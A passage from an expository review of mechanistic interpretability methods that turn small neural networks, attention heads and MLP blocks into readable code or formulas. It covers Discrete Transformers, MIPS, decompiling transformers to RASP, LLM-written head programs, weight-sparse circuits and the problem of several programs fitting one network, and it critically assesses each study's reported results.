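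Even a readable program could be a poor algorithm. One that sorted lists of up to eight tokens ran to about 300 lines, although a hand-written RASP solution needs only two layers with one head each. One head in the 300-line program checks for a 1 when predicting early positions in the output and for a 4 when predicting later ones. If it finds the token, it makes that token more likely at those positions. Rules like this can together reach more than 99% accuracy on short lists, though none of them sorts a list on its own.

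Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, wanted shorter programs that could also do arithmetic. The residual stream of their Discrete Transformer is a plain list of numbers, $h$, and each module adds its output to the end of the list. Before a module computes anything, it picks the numbers it will read:

$$u = S(W_{\text{read}}, \tau)\, h$$

$W_{\text{read}}$ holds learned scores, and $S$ turns each row of scores into weights at temperature $\tau$. As the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1 during training, each row changes from a blend into a single 1 among zeros, so $u$ ends up as a straight copy of the chosen numbers. Attention hardens in the same way. By the end, each head copies one number from one earlier position and does nothing else to it, which leaves nearly all the arithmetic to tiny MLPs that usually have two inputs and one output. (A final weighted sum does the rest.)

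This division of labour makes extraction much easier. Because a head can only copy, researchers need to find only which position it copies from, not how it calculates its attention scores. Zhang and colleagues used validation data to test whether each head always copies from a fixed number of steps back, or copies the largest or smallest value in a recent window. Some heads matched neither pattern, but later modules did not use their outputs or gave them negligible weight.

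For each small MLP, the researchers recorded inputs and outputs and gave them to PySR, a symbolic regression program that searches for a short formula to fit the data. The search is manageable with only two inputs. They then assembled the program backwards from the output. The network's answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final list, so they dropped those with negligible weights, replaced each remaining number with its definition, and repeated this until only the original inputs were left.

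One of their examples decides whether exactly one of the last two bits is a 1. Two heads both fetch the previous bit, $x_{t-1}$, and an MLP combines it with the current bit, $x_t$:

$$v = 3.57\,(x_{t-1} - 0.41)(x_t - 0.41) - 0.61$$

The output is $-0.56v + 0.17x_t + 0.17x_{t-1}$, once the weights of the two identical heads are added together. Multiplying this out gives roughly

$$0.99\,x_t + 0.99\,x_{t-1} - 2.00\,x_t x_{t-1} + 0.01$$

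Up to rounding, this equals $x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. Few readers would recognise the rule in the raw code, which Zhang and colleagues simplified with algebra software.

The extracted programs scored 100% on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. On the other four, they scored 99% for adding binary numbers, 98% for balanced brackets, 67% for dividing by three and 2% for predicting motion in a magnetic field. On another five tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object, the root-mean-square error was at most 0.009.

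These are good results for small problems. The sequences were normally ten items long, the main experiments used networks with one or two layers, and the benchmark left out tasks whose rules PySR's operators could not express. The method also depends on someone guessing roughly what kind of program to expect. MLPs with two inputs could not learn the parity of three bits, but MLPs with three inputs learned it almost perfectly. Looking up a value by its key required a new type of head, and computing a running average required restoring soft attention. The extraction worked after each change, but in each case the researchers already knew what was missing.

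The design affects which program emerges, too. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network to find the larger of two numbers, it normally did so by arithmetic in an MLP. Without any MLPs, it learned a head that copied the larger number directly. In a simulation of a spring, the network usually learned

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$$

but when the researchers hid the two most recent outputs, it learned the equivalent rule $y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$. An engineer could use this to steer training towards a convenient form. It is less welcome news for anyone hoping to reuse a library of programs across networks, because two networks can behave identically and still need different code.

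Spare capacity in a network mostly adds unnecessary lines to the recovered program. A network with four layers, each containing four heads and four MLPs, produced a 78-line program for adding the last two numbers. A mild penalty on the output weights cut the program to 22 lines and kept the error tiny.

### Turning recurrent networks into lookup tables

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, took the other route with a method called MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). They used recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and carry a vector called the hidden state from each step to the next:

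$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

If the hidden state only takes a limited set of values, then $f$ and $g$ are lookup tables, even if the weights look complicated. MIPS searches for the smallest network that does a task perfectly, simplifies its weights, and groups similar hidden states into clusters. It then tries to label the clusters with bits or whole numbers and finds a formula for each table.

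When the task was to add two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which is what two bits would produce. One bit turned out to be the output and the other the carry. These are the two central lines of the extracted program, with comments added:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d       # output digit: 1 if an odd number of these are 1
next_b = b + c + d > 1   # carry: 1 if at least two of these are 1
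```

Here `c` and `d` are the current digits of the two numbers, and `b` is the carry from the previous step. This is the method children learn for adding on paper, but in base two. Michaud and colleagues also verified that it works for binary numbers of any size.

Simplifying the weights first made the resulting code much easier to read. Without this step, the program for summing the last five numbers started with constants such as 198 and 483 and used updates such as `b-c-d-e+x+480`. With it, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them up. Both programs do the same job, but a reader would learn little more from the first than from the weights.

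MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved 30 when it had to infer a program from examples, and it failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Language models have since become far better at writing code, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest. The benchmark favored MIPS in one way, because Michaud and colleagues discarded every task that their networks had not learned perfectly. Even so, extraction failed on nearly half of the remaining tasks. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries into a lookup table, so no simple formula fitted it. In other cases, such as finding the most common number, the network stored a continuous quantity that does not fall into clusters.

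Zhang and colleagues drew most of their tasks from this benchmark and described their results as comparable to those of MIPS. On the 24 whole-number tasks, MIPS scored 100% on 21 and the Discrete Transformer on 20. But the 24 included only three of the 30 tasks that MIPS had failed, so the comparison gives little evidence about which method would do better on the other 27.

### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

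MIPS relies on a recurrent network's hidden state, which stores all of the network's memory in one place. A transformer has no equivalent, because its attention heads can read from every earlier position. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to decompile small GPT-2-style transformers without changing their training.

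They translate the network into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that keeps the transformer's own softmax averaging. A program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which record the token and its position as a list of zeros with a single 1. `select` compares a query variable $v_q$ at position $i$ with a key variable $v_k$ at position $s$, using a table of numbers $A$:

$$\alpha(i,s) = v_q(i)^\top A\, v_k(s)$$

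`aggregate` applies softmax to these scores and uses the resulting weights to average another variable, as an attention head does. `project` converts a variable into scores for the next token. If both variables in a `select` are about tokens, each entry of $A$ shows how strongly one token attends to another. The program refers to tokens and positions, which largely avoids the problem of the residual stream's undocumented format.

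An exact translation needs one assumption. Before each head or MLP block, a GPT-2-style network applies layer normalisation, which rescales a vector $x$ according to its own spread. Huang and colleagues replace the division with a constant:

$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (x-\bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of the vector's entries, $\sigma^2(x)$ is their variance, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$, $\gamma'$ and $\beta$ are fixed parameters. Because of the division, when one component writes a larger output to the stream, the contributions of all the others shrink. Replacing the division with a constant keeps each contribution separate, so the researchers can follow it through the network. They prove that if this replacement leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, some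 D-RASP program has exactly the same outputs as the network, and they show how to calculate that program from the weights.

That program is usually far too long to read. Each head creates a new version of every existing variable, and the MLP block then doubles the total. In a network with four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head also needs a `select` line for every pair of variables. One network with four layers of four heads, trained to find the most frequent letter in a string, translated into 16,201,616 lines, about 16 million of them `select` lines in the last layer.

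The next step removes the connections that don't matter to the network's predictions. Each connection gets an adjustable gate, and closing the gate replaces the information passing through with a constant. Huang and colleagues train all the gates together, with a penalty for departing from the network's original predictions and another for every open gate. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they start with connections between whole components, then split those that remain into finer pieces. They learn the constants for layer normalisation during the same process.

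Finally, they try to replace the remaining tables and MLPs with primitives from a small library. One primitive matches identical tokens, another matches the previous position, and another picks the largest entry in a list. They keep a primitive only if the program's output still matches the network's often enough.

For the task of finding the most frequent letter, the translation shrank from 16,201,616 lines to 3. The short program averages the `token` variable over the whole string to get each letter's share of the text, then uses those shares as the scores for the answer and applies softmax. The translation of a one-layer network for the same task had only 56 lines and shrank to the same program.

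### Copying a list, line by line

Another of the networks copies a list of numbers in which no number appears twice. The input is a start marker, the list and a separator, and the network has to repeat the list and then produce an end marker. Without the special handling of markers, the extracted program amounts to this:

```
s1 = select(query=pos, key=pos, where key == query - 1)
a1 = aggregate(s1, token)      # the token just before each position
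s2 = select(query=token, key=a1, where key == query)
a2 = aggregate(s2, token)      # the token that came after the earlier copy
prediction = softmax(a2 + a constant preference for the end marker)
```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9. The first two lines label each position with the token before it:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator |
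| Previous token (`a1`) | none | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 |

At the separator, a special rule makes the program retrieve the first number, so it outputs 14. The latest token is now 14, so the program searches for an earlier position whose label is 14, finds position 2, and outputs 23. In the same way, the label 23 leads to position 3, which gives 6, and the label 6 leads to position 4, which gives 9. The label 9 leads only to the separator, which leaves nothing to copy, so the constant preference makes the program output the end marker.

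This is the induction head again, but here an automatic procedure found it and wrote it as code. The code also shows that the method would fail on lists with repeated numbers. In the list 5, 8, 5, 3, the label 5 appears at two positions, so `a2` would be half 8 and half 3, and the program could not determine which is correct. Huang and colleagues trained a network on lists with repeated numbers but no repeated pairs, and it matched the two latest tokens instead of one.

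Replacing the learned tables with primitives raised the copying program's accuracy on the task from 93% to 100%, and its match accuracy with the network from 92% to 94%. These figures are hard to reconcile. The network was right at least 99% of the time in every range of lengths, so a program with 100% accuracy should have matched it almost everywhere.

Most of the published programs are less tidy than the one for copying. Across all of them, primitives replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs. The others remain as tables of numbers, which Huang and colleagues display as heat maps, or as small learned functions, which they interpret by looking at sample inputs and outputs. The sorting program has only five lines but is less simple than that sounds, because the first line contains a table with more than 22,500 entries and the third is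 an MLP that no primitive could replace. When plotted, the table shows a fairly clear pattern in which each number attends most strongly to numbers slightly larger than itself.

Some of the learned functions are elegant. One network checked strings of brackets that could be nested at most four deep. It averages over the string, which gives the shares of opening and closing brackets but not their counts, and the depth can't be calculated from these shares alone. But the start marker appears exactly once, so its share equals that of a single bracket, and the network can use it as a unit. The network allows another opening bracket only when the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of the start marker.

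### The networks that can be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task they kept the network that did best on the longer inputs, and counted it as generalising if it got at least 90% right in the longest range. They counted decompilation as successful if some program reached a match accuracy of at least 90% on inputs of up to 150 tokens. The formal languages in the second row are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as correctly nested brackets, and the network had to predict which symbols could come next. Both sets of tasks showed the same tendency.

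| Tasks | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Earlier theoretical work had led them to expect this. Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that a transformer trained on short inputs will handle longer ones if the task has a short RASP program. The copying program shows why this is plausible, since it refers to "the previous position" and "the same token", neither of which depends on the length of the list. A network that has instead learned many rules for particular lengths has no short program to extract, and there is no reason to expect its rules to work at new lengths.

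The algorithmic tasks on which the transformer failed to generalise were binary addition, parity, and copying strings with many repetitions. Addition and parity have very short programs, and MIPS had recovered both from recurrent networks. But the transformer got only half of the additions right even at the lengths it had trained on. So a particular network may not have learned a short program for a task even when one exists.

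Failure to decompile a network is weaker evidence than success, because the method depends on replacing layer normalisation with a constant. If that changes the network's behaviour, the method fails whether or not a short program exists. Five networks for formal languages generalised perfectly but could not be decompiled for this reason. One of them recognised strings made of any number of copies of "abab", a rule that a person could code in one line. Another checked brackets nested up to 3 deep, although decompilation worked for depths of 2, 4 and 12. Depth 3 seems unlikely to be special, so the problem probably lies in how that network learned the task.

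The pattern also weakened a little when Huang and colleagues retrained the same architectures from different random starting points, with ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. For copying lists in which no pair repeats, all ten networks generalised but only seven could be decompiled. For a task that interleaved three majority votes, none generalised, yet two could be decompiled. Only one of the ten counting networks generalised, so the clean result for the eight tasks depends partly on having picked the best network for each.

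The retrained networks, however, are good evidence that functions recur across training runs. All ten networks trained on the most-frequent-letter task gave the same program, even though pruning left them with seven different patterns of connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise found that circuits with different connections can perform the same function, and here that function is written out as code.

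Huang and colleagues tested whether networks that generalise poorly are hard to decompile only because the program has to reproduce their mistakes on long inputs. They took six networks that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens, the lengths they were trained on, but bad at longer ones. When the program only had to match the network on inputs of up to 50 tokens, three of the networks became decompilable. For the other three, match accuracy stayed close to zero once they simplified the layer normalisation, so this method can fail even on a network that is almost perfect on the inputs it was trained for.

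The 90% threshold is stricter than it sounds because an input counts as a match only if the program and network agree at every position where the network has to give an answer. Still, a program can pass while disagreeing with the network on one input in ten, which would be a lot for code meant to replace the network. Two of the published programs fell below the threshold, to 86% and 80%, once primitives replaced their learned tables. In both cases, a different network trained on the same task gave a program that stayed above 90%.

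### From one task to a language model

Nobody has yet recovered a complete program from a language model. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple RASP program could express a whole language model, because the training text is so varied. Predicting the next word takes grammar and much knowledge about the world, as well as procedures such as copying. A complete program would have to contain all of that knowledge in some form, and rewriting tables of facts as code does not make them shorter.

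Friedman and colleagues trained a Transformer Program on a task closer to ordinary language, labelling the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences. The vocabulary was limited to 10,000 words, and sentences had at most 32 words. The program scored 76.1 on the standard F1 measure, against 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. But its code consists largely of word classes and weights. One class contains "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England", while another contains "German", "television", "Foreign" and "newspaper". A reader can find in the code that a word is more likely to be a place if "at" or "In" comes before it. Friedman and colleagues suggest reading such a program as a collection of separate features, because there is no single algorithm to find.

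Size is a further obstacle. By Huang and colleagues' counting rule, a full translation of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would have more than $10^{32}$ lines. They prune without ever writing out the full program, so its length doesn't by itself rule out the method, but nearly everything has to be removable. This was true of the small networks that generalised. But most of the networks that broke the layer-normalisation assumption stayed dense even when the researchers restored the original normalisation. A language model could easily be closer to the dense networks, since Li and Subramani found that most of the important neurons change from one example to the next.

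Layer normalisation may be less of a problem. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baroni and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models as large as GPT-2 XL to work without the usual normalisation and lost little performance. The program-recovery method would also need adapting to newer models, because it assumes GPT-2's way of encoding position.

Even choosing the inputs for the test would be hard. For a copying network, researchers can generate random lists and check every answer. The best predictor of success was whether the network still worked on inputs up to three times as long as its training inputs, and there is no obvious equivalent for ordinary text. A program that matched a language model on 90% of news articles might match it far less often on legal contracts.

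A more realistic hope, shared by Huang and colleagues, is that language models contain small programs for particular algorithmic tasks. Induction heads are the best evidence, since they have the same structure as the copying program and researchers have found them in real language models. Huang and colleagues leave the search for other such programs to future work. An extracted program would have to run inside a model that still does everything else with learned weights.

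## Replacing parts of a language model with code

Hayes and colleagues used Python programs to supply some of the attention patterns in four ordinary language models: BERT-base (144 attention heads), GPT-2 Small (144), TinyLlama-1.1B (704), and Llama-3.2-3B (672).

The programs replace only part of what a head does, since what the head copies still depends on learned weights. In GPT-2 Small, the query and key matrices, which the code makes redundant, hold about a sixth of each layer's weights. Replacing a quarter of the heads therefore makes only about 4% of the layers' weights redundant.

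### Writing a program for each head

1. Hayes and colleagues ran each target model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and recorded every head's attention matrix.
2. They kept the strongest 2.5% of the attention weights and listed them in a prompt as pairs of tokens, such as "everywhere" attending to itself with a weight of 1.000.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a function to reproduce the pattern. It could use NumPy for arithmetic and two language-processing libraries, spaCy and NLTK.
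4. The pipeline scored the function against the real matrices. Code that didn't run got zero.
5. Claude received the sentences on which the function had done best and worst, with the real and predicted patterns side by side, and revised it once. The researchers kept whichever version scored better on new sentences.
6. They tried all the programs for a model on all of its heads, and gave each head the one that fitted best.

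The $150 bill covered about 35 million input tokens and 3.5 million output tokens. Claude wrote nearly 4,000 candidate programs, and the final library (called "the library" here) has 1,664, one for each head in the four models. But the abstract gives the number of programs as "fewer than 1,000." That figure may leave out programs that were not the best fit for any head, but the paper doesn't explain it.

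Some of these programs may be less code-like than they look, because spaCy's grammar parser is itself a trained model. A function that calls it to find the subject of a sentence moves some of the learning into the parser instead of removing it. The functions also receive the whole sentence, so a parse can depend on later words. A head in GPT-2 can't use later words when it processes an earlier one.

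The prompt names the model and the head, and GPT-2's heads are among the most studied, so Claude may have written some functions partly from memory. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a strong effect of memory when giving Claude Opus 5.5 the raw weights of small image classifiers. Claude did the local arithmetic accurately and could tell which outputs belonged together. But when Ahmed changed the order of the categories, Claude still named them in the standard order of a well-known dataset, and every pair it interpreted was wrong.

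The scoring step is a reasonable safeguard against this, because a remembered guess scores well only if it predicts attention on new sentences. The programs' labels are less protected, because Hayes and colleagues had a language model sort the programs into six categories, such as first-token and syntactic, using the descriptions Claude had written of its own functions.

### Measuring the fit

The score is intersection over union (IoU). If $A$ is the head's real attention matrix and $\hat{A}$ is the program's,

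$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,\hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Take the three tokens "Lily ran home" and a program that always attends to the first token:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.8&0.2&0\\0.7&0.1&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat{A}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The smaller entries add up to $1+0.8+0.7=2.5$. The larger ones add up to $1+1+0.2+1+0.1+0.2=3.5$, so the IoU is $2.5/3.5$, or about 71%.

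Because each row of both matrices adds up to one, a program that puts a share $s$ of the attention in the right place has an IoU of $s/(2-s)$. In the example, $s$ is 83% and the IoU is about 71%, so the IoU is somewhat lower than the share of attention the program gets right.

The best program for each head had a mean IoU of 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3.2-3B, which corresponds to roughly 82%, 85% and 88% of attention in the right place. The appendix gives lower means for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, 61% and 67%, and only these agree with the improvements reported elsewhere in the paper. The fit was worst in BERT, whose heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones, so a program has more to predict.

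Hayes and colleagues suggest that heads become easier to describe as models grow, because each head has a narrower role. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from only three models, which also differ in many other ways. In their appendix, they also describe the fits for Llama-3.2-3B as generally moderate and those for GPT-2 as more confident, which is hard to reconcile with means of 79% for Llama-3.2-3B and 69% for GPT-2.

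A more serious problem is that IoU measures how much of a head's attention a program reproduces, whether or not that attention affects the output. An induction head attends mostly to the first token, which has almost no effect on the output, and changes the output substantially only when a token repeats. On text with few repeats, the one-line program above would score very well on an induction head even though it doesn't perform induction at all. Hayes and colleagues note that many of the Llama heads in their first-token group occasionally do something else.

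### One program, many heads

For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. (The researchers didn't run this comparison for Llama-3.2-3B.) The program written for the head was the best one for only six of GPT-2's 144 heads and one of TinyLlama's 704. Picking a program for each head at random from its model's library would have matched one head per model with its own program on average. So in TinyLlama, programs had no visible advantage on the heads they were written for.

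This is partly because the tailored programs were poor. Their mean IoU was 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama, and using the best program from the library instead raised these figures by 15 and 39 percentage points. A few generic programs evidently fit most heads better than the programs Claude wrote for each one. In Llama-3.2-3B, too, a narrow set of programs performed best across nearly all layers.

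That is decent evidence that attention patterns recur within a network, but weaker evidence that functions do, because two heads can attend to the same word and copy different information from it. One of the most common patterns also involves hardly any function. A head with nothing to do must still attend to something, usually the first token, and researchers call this an attention sink. First-token programs dominate the early layers of GPT-2, while grammatical ones are more common in the middle layers.

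A better measure of recurrence would be the number of different programs needed to fit, say, 90% of the heads above some threshold. Leaving out the sinks would improve it further.

### Running the model with code inside

Hayes and colleagues replaced heads with code in order of fit, starting with the best. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on TinyStories rose by as little as 16% on average. Claude had worked from the same kind of text, so this figure is weak evidence about other kinds.

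By comparison with the 16% figure, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% when the researchers gave heads programs from the wrong category, even before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. This increase mostly shows that wrong attention is harmful, so it is weaker support for the right programs than its size suggests. Forcing an idle head to copy real words adds noise that the rest of the model was not trained to handle. The categories also failed the researchers' own test of whether they were distinct.

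Setting the head's output to zero is the more useful comparison, because it shows how much the model loses without the head. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, the programs did better than zeroing at every level of replacement tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or zeroed. Hayes and colleagues think the heads they replaced earliest are mostly attention sinks, which a model barely needs.

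The question-answering results need the same caution. The researchers tested the models on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, physical reasoning, social situations and causes, and found no significant loss with 30–40% of heads replaced. They conclude that their method almost completely captures the role of that many heads. But deleting the same heads did about as well until roughly half of GPT-2's and a third of TinyLlama's were gone, so over most of that range the benchmarks don't show that code worked better than deletion in those two models. Each accuracy figure also comes from 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

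The programs capture some of the heads' behavior, most clearly in the perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, but less than a reader might infer from the headline numbers. Replacing the best-fitting heads first also makes the test easier. A stricter test would rank heads by how much deleting them harms the model and replace the most important ones first. Many of the remaining heads would be difficult to replace, since a substantial fraction have an IoU below 60%.

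### A vision circuit rebuilt by hand

The programs for attention heads reproduce behaviour without accounting for the weights behind it. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), an older project in computer vision, started with the weights. It examines a family of ten neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at different angles, and explains how earlier layers combine edges into lines and slight curves, then combine those into full curves.

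To test this account, one of the researchers wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of a blank network, without looking at the original weights. The artificial neurons responded to synthetic curves of many sizes and angles much as the original neurons do, though they handled colour and texture less well. This reconstruction went further than the head replacements because it covered the whole mechanism, including what each neuron computes. The result was still a neural network, but a person had chosen its weights for stated reasons.

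The work was manageable because most of the circuit's roughly 50,000 parameters belong to rotated copies of the same few patterns, which cut the amount to understand by a factor of about 50. Images are full of shapes that appear at every angle, but text has no obvious equivalent, so repetition may not reduce the work as much in language models.

### Training models to have simpler parts

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models whose parts would be easier to describe. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections to trace.

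The researchers trained the models on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with the rest of the model fixed at its average values. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons, attention channels, and points where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream) and nine connections. It amounts to this:

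```
for t in earlier_tokens:
    is_quote[t] = t opens a string        # one MLP neuron
    kind[t] = +1 if double, -1 if single  # another MLP neuron
attend to tokens where is_quote is high, and copy kind   # one attention head
```

This is close to what the full proposal requires, because it covers an MLP and the copied value as well as the attention pattern. But the circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them. Code that replaced those components would also have to handle the other 32 correctly.

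A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and predicted that the model would then close a nested list with too few brackets. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unknown failure is better evidence for an explanation than a good fit on familiar examples. The small bracket-checking network that Huang and colleagues decompiled avoids the dilution error by using the start marker as a unit of length.

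The small circuits may still misdescribe the model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main result on models trained on simple stories, then applied the same kind of search to a nonsense task. The circuit had to output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which no well-trained model would do. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Since the search can find a circuit for behaviour the model doesn't have, it can presumably also find the wrong circuit for behaviour the model does have.

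Gao and colleagues also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and don't expect them to match the most capable models. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned converters between the two sets of activations. They edited the sparse model's activations to represent a single quotation mark instead of a double one, then converted the edit into a change to the dense model's activations. This made the dense model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect. This method might let researchers study a dense model through a more readable sparse one, but the results are preliminary.

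In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe single weights. They set one MLP weight to zero, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short Python functions to describe those places. One function might return true after a quotation mark. They then restored the weight only where the function returned true, and measured how much of the lost performance this recovered.

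They also guarded against vague descriptions by requiring that the function apply to at most half of the positions in the text, and that switching the weight on at the other positions recover little. Hayes and colleagues could add a similar guard by scoring only the attention that doesn't go to the first token.

| Model | Weights described, same text | Weights described, new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
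| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The last column counts only weights whose descriptions held up reliably over ten new samples of text. Sparse training helps, although most of the surviving weights have no good description. In the two dense models, 9.0% and 5.0% of the weights had descriptions that passed on a single new sample, but very few of these passed the stricter test over ten. The functions also couldn't replace the weights, because they indicate only when a weight matters and don't compute its effect.

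### Replacing MLP blocks

MLP blocks hold most of a transformer's weights and dominate the circuits that different tasks share, so any large-scale conversion to code has to handle them. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) replaced some of the 28 MLP blocks in Qwen2.5-1.5B with formulas. They searched for the formulas with PySR, which Zhang and colleagues had applied to MLPs with two inputs. But each Qwen block takes in 1,536 numbers and expands them to 8,960, far too many for PySR to search.

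Tan and colleagues therefore first compressed the data with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They kept 32 directions for the inputs and eight for the outputs. PySR then searched for eight formulas, each with up to 32 variables. For comparison, the researchers also tested the model with the original MLP running on compressed data, and with the block removed. The table gives the rise in perplexity from a starting value of 10.79.

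| Blocks replaced | Formulas | Original MLP with compression | Block removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

Replacing blocks with formulas consistently does less damage than removing them, so the formulas capture part of what the blocks compute. With one block replaced, though, they avoid only about a fifth of the damage that removal causes. The blocks replaced earliest were also the easiest, because Tan and colleagues started with those that mattered least. Replacing only the first block in the network raised perplexity by 107, and replacing only the second raised it by 1,982.

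Tan and colleagues attribute the damage more to compression than to the formulas. This fits the results for up to three replaced blocks, where the formulas worsened performance almost exactly as much as compression alone, but not the result for the second block, where compression alone worsened it by only 4.8. With many blocks replaced, the formulas did much better than the original MLPs on compressed data, perhaps because simple formulas are less sensitive to the distorted inputs that earlier replacements produce.

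These formulas wouldn't help an auditor much. Each variable is a mixture of all 1,536 numbers in the vector and has no known meaning. The equations are readable, but the quantities in them are not. (In this experiment, the aim was mainly to make the model faster.)

A model designed for this from the start could avoid the difficulty. *MemoryLLM* (2026) describes transformers whose MLP blocks receive only the current token's starting vector, with no information about the surrounding text. Such a block always gives the same output for the same token, so in principle a table with one row per token could replace it exactly. Engineers can't apply this to existing models.

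*Kolpona* (2026) goes in the opposite direction and writes small programs into MLP blocks. In the Qwen models it uses, one neuron adds this vector to the residual stream:

$$\Delta(x) = u\,\mathrm{silu}(g^\top x)\,(p^\top x)$$

$x$ is the block's input, and silu is a smooth function that is near zero for strongly negative numbers. A person chooses all three vectors. The vector $g$ determines when the neuron acts, $p$ reads a signal the model already computes, and $u$ raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. The method corrects particular habits in models that write chip designs. In a 4-billion-parameter model, it overwrites rarely active neurons, and in a 27-billion-parameter model, it adds 128 blank neurons to each block.

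A single MLP neuron can therefore implement a readable rule if someone designs it that way. Trained neurons have the same form, but ordinary training doesn't push them towards one clear function. The hand-written rules also depend on the learned signals that $p$ reads, so you can't tell when a rule will fire just by reading it.

### Why different programs can fit equally well

Researchers test a program on a sample of inputs, and no score can separate two programs that agree on the whole sample. Drori's experiments include a clear case. The prompts looked like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the model had to continue with the pronoun for the first person, here "him". In all the prompts that Drori used to find circuits, the two people had opposite genders, so these two rules gave the same answers:

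```
return "him" if gender(name_1) == "male" else "her"   # match the first name
return "her" if gender(name_2) == "male" else "him"   # choose the opposite of the second
```

When both people had the same gender, the model was still right 81% of the time, so it must mostly have used something like the first rule. Drori ran the circuit search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs met the accuracy target. Many of those circuits behaved like the second rule and almost always failed when the genders matched, but this was not visible in their original scores.

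Programs can also work differently and still produce the same output, because one part of a component can make up for another. In one of Drori's models, a head attended strongly to the person's name. In the extracted circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, but the circuit still worked because the only values left to copy were ones that responded to names. Similarly, when a program replaces a head's attention pattern, moving attention between two words barely changes the head's output if the head would copy almost nothing from either, although it does change the IoU. A program with a low IoU can therefore be a good replacement, and one with a high IoU can still miss the part that matters.

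A more thorough search doesn't remove the ambiguity. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same network's behaviour, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that passed causal tests. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the number of valid explanations grows sharply with network size.

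Alternative circuits are sometimes interchangeable, as were the copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits resulting from different, defensible choices of analysis were not interchangeable. So an engineer can't assume that a second circuit is another description of the first.

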